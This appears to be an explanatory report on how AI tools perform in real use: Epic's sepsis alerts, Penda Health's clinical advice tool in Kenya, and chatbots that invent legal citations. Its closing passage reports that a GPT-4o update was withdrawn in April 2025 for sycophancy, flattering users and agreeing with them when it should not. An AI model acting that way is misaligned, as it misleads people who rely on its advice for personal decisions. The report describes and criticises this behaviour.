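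| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it flagged, was 33% (843 of 2,552). Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were correct, was 12% (843 of 6,971). Staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. An alert was still somewhat informative, since it raised a patient's probability of sepsis from 7% to 12%.

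The same results look much better when reported as accuracy, since the model classified 80% of all stays correctly. But a model that never raised an alert would have been 93% accurate, because 93% of stays involved no sepsis.

Sensitivity and positive predictive value depend on the threshold, so researchers also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which covers every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1. The sepsis model's AUROC was 0.63 (interval 0.62 to 0.64), whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

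Many of the correct alerts would also have given doctors no new information. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, which is one such patient for every 38 alerts. A clinician told MedCity News (2021) that warnings seemed to come up two or three times a day and distressed nurses, who wondered each time whether they were failing the patient. One set of alerts was for a patient whose lung disease had caused breathlessness and a rapid heart rate.

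### Epic's reply and later tests

Epic and the Michigan researchers had partly measured different things. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, add that the model used antibiotics as an input. A score that rises because a doctor has just ordered antibiotics can look accurate in a test, but it adds nothing to what she already suspects. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

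Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company as saying that a higher threshold would suit ward doctors and nurses and produce fewer false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold cannot catch more cases, and the model already missed 67% of them at the lower one. The threshold also does not affect the AUROC. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. This would be a benefit if staff could pick those patients out from nearly 7,000 alerts.

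Results at other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites AUROCs for the first version ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments and found a sensitivity of 14.7% within six hours. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A hospital therefore couldn't assume that the model would work there because it worked elsewhere.

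STAT reports that, over time, doctors began ignoring the alerts or hospitals turned them off. The adoption count falls when a hospital turns the model off, but it still includes hospitals where doctors have stopped reading the alerts. Response rates can be modest even where managers monitor them. A physician at one such hospital told CAP Today that staff were probably responding to 50% to 60% of sepsis alerts within 30 minutes.

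### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports, based on company documents STAT obtained, that Epic recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use and adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Both changes addressed criticisms of the first version.

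Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, including Michigan. At each site, they set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases.

| Range across the four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of alerts that were right | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version did better at every site. It did nearly as well when the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a blood lactate test or a culture, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90. It can therefore probably identify some cases of sepsis before doctors suspect them.

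The model still raises many false alarms because sepsis is rare. Of every 1,000 visits at Michigan, about 41 involved sepsis, and the model would flag 25 of these. It would also flag 17% of the other 959, or about 163 visits, so only 25 of 188 alerts (13%) would be correct. That share is about the same as in the 2021 audit, but this time the model caught 60% of sepsis cases instead of 33%. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the comparison is rough.

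These figures are calculated per visit, so a flag counts as correct even if sepsis develops days later. A nurse is more likely to want to know whether a patient is about to deteriorate. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that would develop within the next 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for some hours, which reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

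The results also leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour of a visit unless the patient had a blood count, because those scores are unreliable. All four systems had trained the model on their own data, so the results are little evidence of how it performs at hospitals that skip this step. The study also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

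*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) reports an average AUROC of only 0.65 for the sepsis model. But an Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that the review's studies mostly tested first-generation models (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). The four-system study is the better guide for hospitals that use the second version.

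By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version. More than 100 organisations still used the first, four years after the Michigan audit and nearly three years after Epic released the replacement. Some of them may lack the staff or data to train the new version. A total count of hospitals using Epic's sepsis model would combine two products of very different quality.

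### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, treat most of the patients. Penda's AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o, a long-outdated OpenAI model, to check their notes and decisions for mistakes. In the first version, launched in February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. They used the tool in about 60% of visits (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

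The 60% figure partly reflected clinicians' judgment, because they could choose not to press the button. The second version, from January 2025, has no button. It runs in the background whenever a clinician finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis, so its use no longer depends on whether clinicians like it. It shows a green tick, a yellow bell or a red pop-up. Clinicians can ignore the bell but have to acknowledge the pop-up before they continue. They can then change their decision or keep it.

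Penda switched on the new version for half its clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic. For the other half, it ran the tool silently and recorded what they would have seen. Penda then compared how often the two groups finished a visit with a red alert unresolved. At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so seeing the alerts made little difference. This was partly because the software was slow and delivered some advice too late to be useful.

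Penda sped the tool up, appointed respected colleagues to promote it, coached clinicians individually, and showed them how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. This improvement would not have shown up in usage logs, because the tool was running in the background both before and after these changes.

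The alerts tracked the quality of care, although a ranking like this could tempt clinicians to reword their notes until the alert clears. Independent physicians found treatment errors in 68% of the visits that ended with a red alert about treatment, compared with 34% of those that ended with a green tick.

### Fewer errors and happy clinicians

The study covered 39,849 visits in early 2025. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of those visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After Penda began its coaching, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, which implies that clinicians made treatment errors in about 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it. In the month before the coaching, the reduction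 in treatment errors was only 4%, which could easily have been due to chance.

All 36 clinicians who answered a survey said the tool improved the quality of their care, and 75% said it did so substantially. However, 21 of the 57 clinicians with access did not reply, and they may have liked it less. Some of those who did reply complained that its recommendations kept changing, or that it flagged injections as a problem even after they had recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

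Clinicians could also rate each piece of advice with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They rated only about one in eight, and 94.5% of those ratings were positive. The positive share was lowest in the first two weeks, at about 87%. Approval was a poor guide to whether clinicians acted on the advice, because in those same weeks clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved almost as often as those who couldn't see them.

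The measured reduction in errors is stronger evidence than the survey, but some of it may reflect better record-keeping rather than better care. The physicians judged care from the written notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. OpenAI also funded the study, employed several of the researchers and selected the physicians.

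When Penda phoned patients about a week later, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and most patients did not respond. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones). The researchers suggest that patients were reacting to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. A clinic that judged its prescribing by how many patients went elsewhere could therefore have mistaken inappropriate prescribing for good prescribing.

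### The randomized trial

A trial designed to measure patient outcomes began within days of that study's end. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research.

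The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events. Neither group knew which clinicians had the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. The unadjusted odds ratio is 1.08, meaning the odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool. But after adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.77, or 23% lower odds of failure with the tool (interval 0.55 to 1.08).

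The two results can point in opposite directions if one group has more patients at clinics where treatment fails more often. In this made-up example, the tool cuts failures by a fifth at both clinics:

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

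The tool looks harmful in the bottom row because most patients whose clinicians had it went to Clinic B, where more treatments fail with or without AI. The real trial was also unbalanced, because it randomly assigned 103 clinicians rather than thousands of individual patients. At the Kawangware clinic, for example, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it, while at the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. The main analysis adjusted only for clinic and clinician, so differences among clinics and among clinicians must account for the reversal.

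The adjusted estimate is the fairer comparison, but its interval includes an odds ratio of 1, so it does not establish that the tool helped. Estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical model pulls the estimates for small clinics towards the overall average, which weakens this support.

### Why a small benefit is hard to find

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. A smaller benefit would require many more patients. A standard approximation for the number needed in each group is

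n ≈ 1.5 × 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool, and 7.84 is the value for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The trial's planners used the factor of 1.5 because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results.

The formula gives a total of about 7,000 patients for a fall from 2% to 1%. The trial aimed for 9,000, partly to allow for dropouts. A fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 32,000 patients, and a fall to 1.8% about 220,000, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates. Deaths and hospital admissions matter more than treatment failure, but there were only 31 among the patients in the main analysis. Simulations after the trial suggested that a study of such rare events would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest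 benefit.

Researchers often use process measures instead, which record what clinicians did rather than what happened to patients. Physicians reviewed 2,000 of the trial's visits, and the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the tool group's diagnoses and 71% higher for its treatment plans. But the researchers found no clear difference in how well clinicians prescribed antibiotics for fever, treated high blood pressure or diagnosed malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient, more than the four cents per patient that the language model cost to run.

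Better treatment plans should help patients eventually, but a 13% cut in treatment errors might have little effect on short-term outcomes. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in about half of visits, whereas treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial. Although the two studies used different definitions, most primary care patients evidently recover within two weeks even when their treatment plan is imperfect.

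Patients were about equally satisfied in the two groups, with a median score of 4 out of 5, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without the tool.

### Good advice that clinicians did not follow

A panel of physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts, the tool's most serious warnings. The panel rated 49.4% of the advice as definitely safe and appropriate and another 42.4% as mostly so. It considered 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree and was neutral about the rest.

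Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged their decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Even if all the advice they followed fully was sound, they did not fully follow sound advice in at least 723 cases.

Clinicians may have had good reasons for some of the 716 decisions that the panel considered unjustified, though probably not for most of them. The reviewers worked from records, and a clinician may know that a patient cannot afford a test or has already left for the pharmacy. Partial compliance could also mean that a clinician took the most important step and skipped a minor one.

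Low compliance would also make any benefit harder to detect, because the trial measured the effect of having the tool rather than of following its advice. Suppose the advice prevents a quarter of treatment failures, but only when clinicians follow it fully. If they do so for one patient in five, the overall failure rate falls only from 2% to 1.9%. By the same formula, a trial would need about 900,000 patients to detect this difference.

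Comparing patients whose clinicians followed the advice with patients whose clinicians did not would be misleading, because clinicians may be more likely to follow it if they are generally more careful or if the patient is very sick. A fairer test would give every clinician the tool and randomly assign some to the kind of coaching Penda used in 2025.

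## Legal citation errors: court records against controlled tests

Doctors often cannot tell whether an AI tool's advice helped a patient, but a lawyer can find out within minutes whether a court case exists. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, giving each case's name and its location in a reporter (a published series of decisions) or a commercial database. A hallucinated citation is an AI-generated citation to a case that does not exist or does not match the name given. Lawyers can check citations and face penalties for false ones, so one might expect them to abandon a tool that invents cases, or at least to catch the false citations before a judge does.

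The best-known counterexample is *Mata v. Avianca*. In June 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, the penalty was $5,000 and the judge found bad faith, partly because the lawyers had made misleading statements to the court. The story spread around the world, and the software developer Simon Willison hoped at the time that it would "inoculate" other lawyers against the same mistake. Willison (2025) later called that assumption naive. By November 2026, more than 2,300 such cases were on record.

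### How many lawyers use AI

8am's *2026 Legal Industry Report* (2026) draws on an online survey of more than 1,300 people in the legal industry, mostly in North America, from September and October 2025. Nearly 70% used general-purpose AI tools for work, up from 31% a year earlier, according to the ABA Journal. In the same survey, 42% used tools made specifically for lawyers, double the share the year before. The respondents had a wide range of roles, so these are not quite percentages of lawyers.

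Other surveys also find heavy use. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) bases its 83% on just over 700 lawyers. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) puts weekly use at 70% of law-firm attorneys. People who are interested in AI may be more likely to answer such surveys, which would make all these figures too high. The State Bar of Texas's *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that use rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026. This trend is probably more informative than any single figure, because the same organisation surveyed lawyers in the same state twice.

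Among Texas lawyers who used AI, 53% used it for legal research, the most common use and the task in which a hallucinated citation does the most damage. ChatGPT was the most popular tool, used by 63% of them, while 30% used Westlaw/CoCounsel, the most popular legal product.

Bloomberg Law found that competition was the main reason law firms adopted AI, so these adoptions were not all independent judgments of quality. Lawyers also use AI for letters, summaries and contract review, so a lawyer could be right to use ChatGPT every day even if its citations can't be trusted.

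### What the court database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, began collecting court decisions about AI hallucinations in April 2025. His database has grown quickly.

| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 116 |
| Late January 2026 | 912 |
| April 2026 | 1,352 |
| May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

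Charlotin includes a decision if the court discussed AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. As an exception, he also includes some decisions in which someone alleged AI use but the court did not confirm it. Most entries involve fake citations, but some involve other invented content.

A false citation therefore enters the database only if the person filing it fails to remove it, the judge or the other side notices it, the court writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. He finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The database omits false citations that a judge ignores after failing to find the case, and those in disputes that settle before anybody checks the briefs.

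A court can suspect errors in a brief without confirming them. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a court in Kansas warned a man who was representing himself but did not establish whether his brief contained hallucinations. Charlotin ran the brief through PelAIkan, a citation checker he developed and offers to lawyers, and found at least two, but most briefs don't get this kind of second check.

The entries also vary in seriousness, with some recording a heavy fine and others only a warning. Vaquill downloaded the data on 12 October 2026 and counted 587 American entries that involved a lawyer, of which 116 recorded a professional sanction. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a January case, the court decided that a false citation was an innocent mistake by someone who had relied on Bloomberg Law, and imposed no sanction.

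Most entries involve people without a lawyer. Of the 1,492 American cases that Vaquill counted, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), which includes suspected and disputed incidents, provisionally classifies 64% of its 100 entries as involving people without a lawyer and 18% as involving lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear.

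Lee warns that his figures do not establish comparative error rates, and neither do the American ones, so they can't show that lawyers are more careful than people representing themselves, though lawyers may well be. No court logs which filings AI helped to write, whereas robotaxi companies log the miles their cars drive. Suppose that lawyers filed 100,000 AI-assisted documents and people representing themselves filed 20,000. The recorded rates would then be about 0.6% and 4.4%. With 50,000 and 200,000 filings instead, the rates would be about 1.2% and 0.4%, and the lawyers would look worse.

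*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), from the vendor Clio, compares about 955 documented incidents with roughly 40 million court cases filed in the United States since January 2023, a ratio of one in 42,000. This fairly describes how rarely a court case leads to a recorded hallucination, but it is not the failure rate of AI in legal work. The 40 million cases include every case in which nobody used AI, and the 955 incidents are only the errors that somebody noticed and a court wrote about.

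Charlotin drew a reassuring conclusion from his count, telling Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". He may be right that courts can cope with the number they have seen. But he cannot work out how often the tools fail without knowing how many filings were AI-assisted and what share of false citations the courts caught.

### Tests with a known number of citations

In a controlled test, unlike with court records, researchers know how many citations a model produced and can check every one. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight models from the GPT-3.5 generation to GPT-5.1. Each had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025, so someone without a lawyer would probably have used them.

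The Princeton University researchers collected filings in which courts had found AI hallucinations and wrote a prompt for each that could have produced it. One prompt gives the finances of a part-time substitute teacher and asks for an objection, citing relevant cases, to a judge's recommendation that she pay the court's filing fees. The researchers gave the same 92 prompts to all eight models and checked the more than 8,000 resulting citations against CourtListener, a free archive of court records, and Westlaw, a paid one.

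A citation counted as hallucinated if it led to no real case or to a case with a different name. One model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" with a volume and page number that belong to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*. Citations to real cases that didn't support the model's argument were not counted, so the results are a lower bound on all citation errors.

The GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. By mid-2024, the best release of GPT-4o hallucinated 1.23%. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, hallucinated 6.57%, more than five times the GPT-4o rate. The increase is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

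These are rates per citation, but one false citation can be enough to get a filing into trouble. If each citation is false with probability r, independently of the others, then

P(at least one false citation among n) = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

| Rate per citation | Chance of at least one false citation in 15 |
|---|---|
| 25% (GPT-3.5) | 99% |
| 1.23% (best GPT-4o) | 17% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 64% |

A document with more citations is also more likely to contain a false one, and Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations in each document. If a model with the 1.23% rate cites 30 cases instead of 15, the chance of at least one false citation rises from 17% to 31%, even though the model is just as accurate per citation.

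Treating citation errors as independent is a simplification. A model that knows little about an area of law may invent several cases in the same document, in which case fewer documents would contain errors, but those that did would contain more. If GPT-5.1's false citations always came in threes, a document with 15 citations would have a 29% chance of containing any, rather than 64%. The average number of false citations per document would be about one either way.

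The prompts came from filings in which an AI system had already failed, so a lawyer asking about a well-known point of law would probably see fewer false citations. This selection affects the absolute rates more than the comparison between models, since all eight had the same prompts. If GPT-4o wrote many of the original filings, the selection should have made it look worse, yet it did best. GPT-4o also cited the least well-known cases of any model, with a median of 105 citations by other sources, compared with more than 500 for GPT-3.5, so its result can't be explained by citing only famous cases.

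The test shows that a newer model can be worse than an older one at a particular task, which users may not expect. It provides no evidence about paid models, other companies' products or anything OpenAI has released since GPT-5.1. Texas lawyers' use of AI doubled between 2024 and 2026, and for at least part of that time the free version of their favourite tool was getting worse at citing cases. They may have had good reasons to use it more, since newer models were better at many other things and some lawyers probably paid for a stronger version. But nobody could have learned from the adoption figures that these citation errors had become more common.

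### Tools made for lawyers

Like OpenEvidence, specialist legal research tools generate their answers from retrieved documents, which should make invented cases much rarer. Vendors have sometimes promised more. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) describes Charlotin's comparison of their past and present advertising. He thought the main vendors had been somewhat more cautious, but that most had still exaggerated their claims about hallucinations and eventually backtracked, at least implicitly.

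UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Magesh and colleagues found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% when they tested leading specialist products for *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). Those rates are per answer, while the Princeton rates, including GPT-5.1's 6.57%, are per citation, so comparing them does not show that the specialist tools were worse. At the best GPT-4o rate, about 1% per citation, a document with 15 citations has a 17% chance of containing at least one false one, so the same performance can be reported as 1% or 17%. The products may also have changed since the tests.

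The court database cannot show which kind of tool is safer. Vaquill found that only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers named the tool. About 57 mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers. Nobody knows how many filings were written with each tool. Lawyers in trouble may also be more willing to admit using a respected legal product than a free chatbot, which would inflate the count for legal products.

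Still, these entries are enough to show that lawyers need to check the output of specialist legal brands' tools too. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted in 2026 to using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains even when a tool comes from a trusted legal technology provider.

### Why the count rose, and why it may be slowing

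The failure rate in court filings depends on how often the AI invents a case and how often the person filing catches it first. A rising count of recorded failures could mean more use of AI, more errors per use, less checking before filing, or more detection afterwards.

By Vaquill's count, American entries involving lawyers rose 26-fold, from 14 in 2024 to 361 in 2026, even though the 2026 figure stops on 12 October. If the Texas survey is a rough guide to the rest of the country, the share of lawyers using AI only doubled over the same period, so other causes would account for the remaining factor of about 12.

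More errors per use could explain some of that. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every lawyer who used AI had moved from the best GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, cited 15 cases per document and checked none of them. The share of documents with a false citation would have risen from 17% to 64%, a factor of 3.8. With twice as many users, that would produce an eightfold increase in the count, but the actual increase was more than three times as large.

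The rest could come from each lawyer using AI more often. Law360 found that the share of law-firm attorneys who used AI at least three times a week rose from 27% in 2025 to 47% in 2026. Lawyers may also have become less careful as they grew used to the tools. Liu and colleagues report that some have told courts they lacked the time to check their citations, but no survey has measured how often lawyers check.

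Detection has almost certainly improved. Judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for, and anyone can check a suspicious citation with CourtListener's free lookup. Charlotin began collecting cases only in April 2025, and he gave four or five interviews a week for the first six months, which must have prompted some people to send him cases. The tiny figure for 2024 may partly reflect that nobody was keeping this list yet. The data cannot show how much of the increase comes from better detection and how much from less careful filing.

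The running total can only go up, so it can also hide a fall in new cases. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The 2026 total of 1,390 already exceeds that of all earlier years combined, even though the quarterly number has been falling.

Part of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but by then it held only 117 cases from the fourth quarter. If he assigns cases to quarters by decision date, at least 33 of the added cases were decided before the fourth quarter. The counts for the latest quarters will probably rise further, and the fourth quarter still had more than a month left.

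Cases fell by 19% between the first and third quarters. Adoption figures help to interpret this fall because the surveys all show use rising, which makes lower use an unlikely explanation if the fall is real. If AI-assisted filings grew by 10% over the same months, recorded failures per filing fell by about 26%.

Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline. This is plausible, and it would count against Liu and colleagues' prediction that the problem will not correct itself as models improve. The latest model they tested was from late 2025, so their tests can neither confirm nor refute his explanation. Lawyers may also be checking more carefully after seeing others punished. The fall in recorded failures per filing could also mean that courts notice a smaller share of the errors, and there is some reason to think errors are becoming harder to notice.

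### Errors that a lookup cannot find

Liu and colleagues divide citation errors into five types, based on real filings. To test whether AI could find them, they took excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, and planted errors of each type. They also added 300 AI-written summaries of cases. An agent built on GPT-5 then searched CourtListener and the web to decide which citations were wrong. The last column of the table gives its recall, the share of errors it found.

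| Type of error | Example from a real filing | What a checker needs | Errors found by GPT-5 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which leads to no real case | A database lookup | 100% |
| Case name mismatch | "Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.", with a reference number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | A lookup that compares the names | 100% |
| Verbatim misquote | A quotation that does not appear in *Chambers v. NASCO* | The text of the decision | 95% |
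| Content misrepresentation | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, cited for a point about defamation that the decision does not make | The text, and an understanding of it | 83% |
| Incorrect pincite (page reference) | None given in full | The text with official page numbers | 53% |

A lookup can catch the two types of error that made *Mata* famous. A misstated holding, where a lawyer cites a real case for something the court did not decide, is harder to catch because every visible part of the citation is correct. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* explains that such a citation passes a search in KeyCite, a commercial service for checking whether a case is still good law. A skim may even reassure the reader, since the case often concerns a related area of law. To find the error, someone has to read the decision closely and compare it with the claim.

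Some lawyers have removed the visible signs of fabrication from their filings but kept the false legal claims. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who took the quotation marks off invented quotations but kept the false statements of law. In the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the legal claims those cases had supposedly supported, which the court called a coverup. The financial penalties totaled $110,204, the largest involving an American lawyer in Vaquill's count.

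Fabricated citations were the most common type of error in the incidents recorded up to December 2025, according to Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026). But they are the easiest to detect, so they would be recorded most often even if misstated cases were considerably more common in the filings. According to Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit had observed by February 2026 that the problem often took the form of false quotations or statements of law.

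Such a shift could reduce the number of recorded cases even as errors increase. In this made-up example, courts notice half of all fabricated cases but only 5% of misstated ones.

| | Fabricated cases | Misstated cases | All errors | Errors noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 100 | 300 | 400 | 65 |
| Later | 50 | 400 | 450 | 45 |

The number of errors that courts notice could fall by 31% while the total number rises by 12%. The court data neither confirm nor rule out that this has happened. To find out, someone would have to fully check every citation in a random sample of filings, including citations that nobody had questioned.

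Better models may make errors harder to notice. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes the legal AI company Harvey's test of AI-written briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. The cases were real and the writing looked ordinary. Only a lawyer who knows the client's case well is likely to notice that an argument is missing.

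### Whether AI can do the checking

A cheap and accurate checker would let researchers measure the errors that courts miss. The best systems in the Princeton test are useful but make many mistakes. The table gives their recall and precision, which is the share of flagged passages that were wrong.

| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search tools | 58% | 37% |
| GPT-5 as an agent | 84% | 41% |
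| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 63% | 76% |

The GPT-5 agent found more errors, but most of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Code raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors. A court clerk with thousands of filings to screen may prefer Claude Code, while a lawyer about to sign a brief has good reason to accept the GPT-5 agent's false alarms.

Precision would be lower in most real briefs because citation errors are rarer there, just as most sepsis alerts are wrong because sepsis is rare. About a quarter of the citations in the researchers' dataset contained an error. If only 6.57% did, and each system raised false alarms at the same rate, precision would fall to roughly 13% for the GPT-5 agent and 40% for Claude Code. These estimates are rough because the systems sometimes flag several passages for one citation.

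Many of the false alarms come from gaps in the free archives. The test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. The GPT-5 agent wrongly flagged 25% of them and Claude Code 11%. Google's older and cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%, apparently because it treated a missing record as proof that the case was fake. The same gaps made page references hard to check, since for many decisions only the paid services have the official page numbers.

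Models do much better when they are given the text of the decision. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave models the full text of decisions by New York's highest court and asked whether the decision supported a given claim, contradicted it, or did not address it, one claim at a time. The strongest models were right about 97% of the time. They spotted contradictions more easily than claims the decision did not address, and did worst on claims that mentioned a plausible but invented precedent. An AI model wrote most of the 3,396 claims, so real misstatements by lawyers and chatbots may be easier or harder to catch.

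A chatbot can give the same answer twice and still be wrong. The 300 AI-written case summaries in the Princeton dataset came from an earlier study of older models, which labelled a summary as sound if the model gave a consistent answer when asked again. By that standard, 115 of the 300 were sound. When Liu and colleagues checked all 300 against Westlaw, they found only 42 correct, so at least 73 of the 115 were wrong.

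The checkers also found human errors. GPT-5 found more than ten in the original briefs, including a citation to volume 216 of a reporter that should have been to volume 276. A fair measure of AI's effect on the quality of legal work would have to subtract mistakes like these, which lawyers make without AI. Most are trivial compared with an invented case, and Liu and colleagues write that fabricated citations were rare before language models.

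How easily users can discover a false citation depends on where they live and what they can afford. Canada has a free public database, CanLII, with nearly complete coverage of court decisions since 2001, and one Canadian tribunal has said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search". American courts cannot assume that checking is as easy for someone without a lawyer, who may have no access to Westlaw and may not know that a chatbot can invent cases. For that person, a chatbot's citation is close to a credence good. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, suggest that AI companies build citation checks into their free products and that courts screen documents at or before filing. Screening every filing would also give courts the denominator for an error rate, which Charlotin's database lacks.

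## When users prefer the worse answer: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

People who ask a chatbot whether to leave a partner or quit a job can't look up the answer, as a lawyer can look up a cited case, so they may judge it by how it feels to read. In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on a small number of users, who liked it. The company released the update to everyone but withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have.

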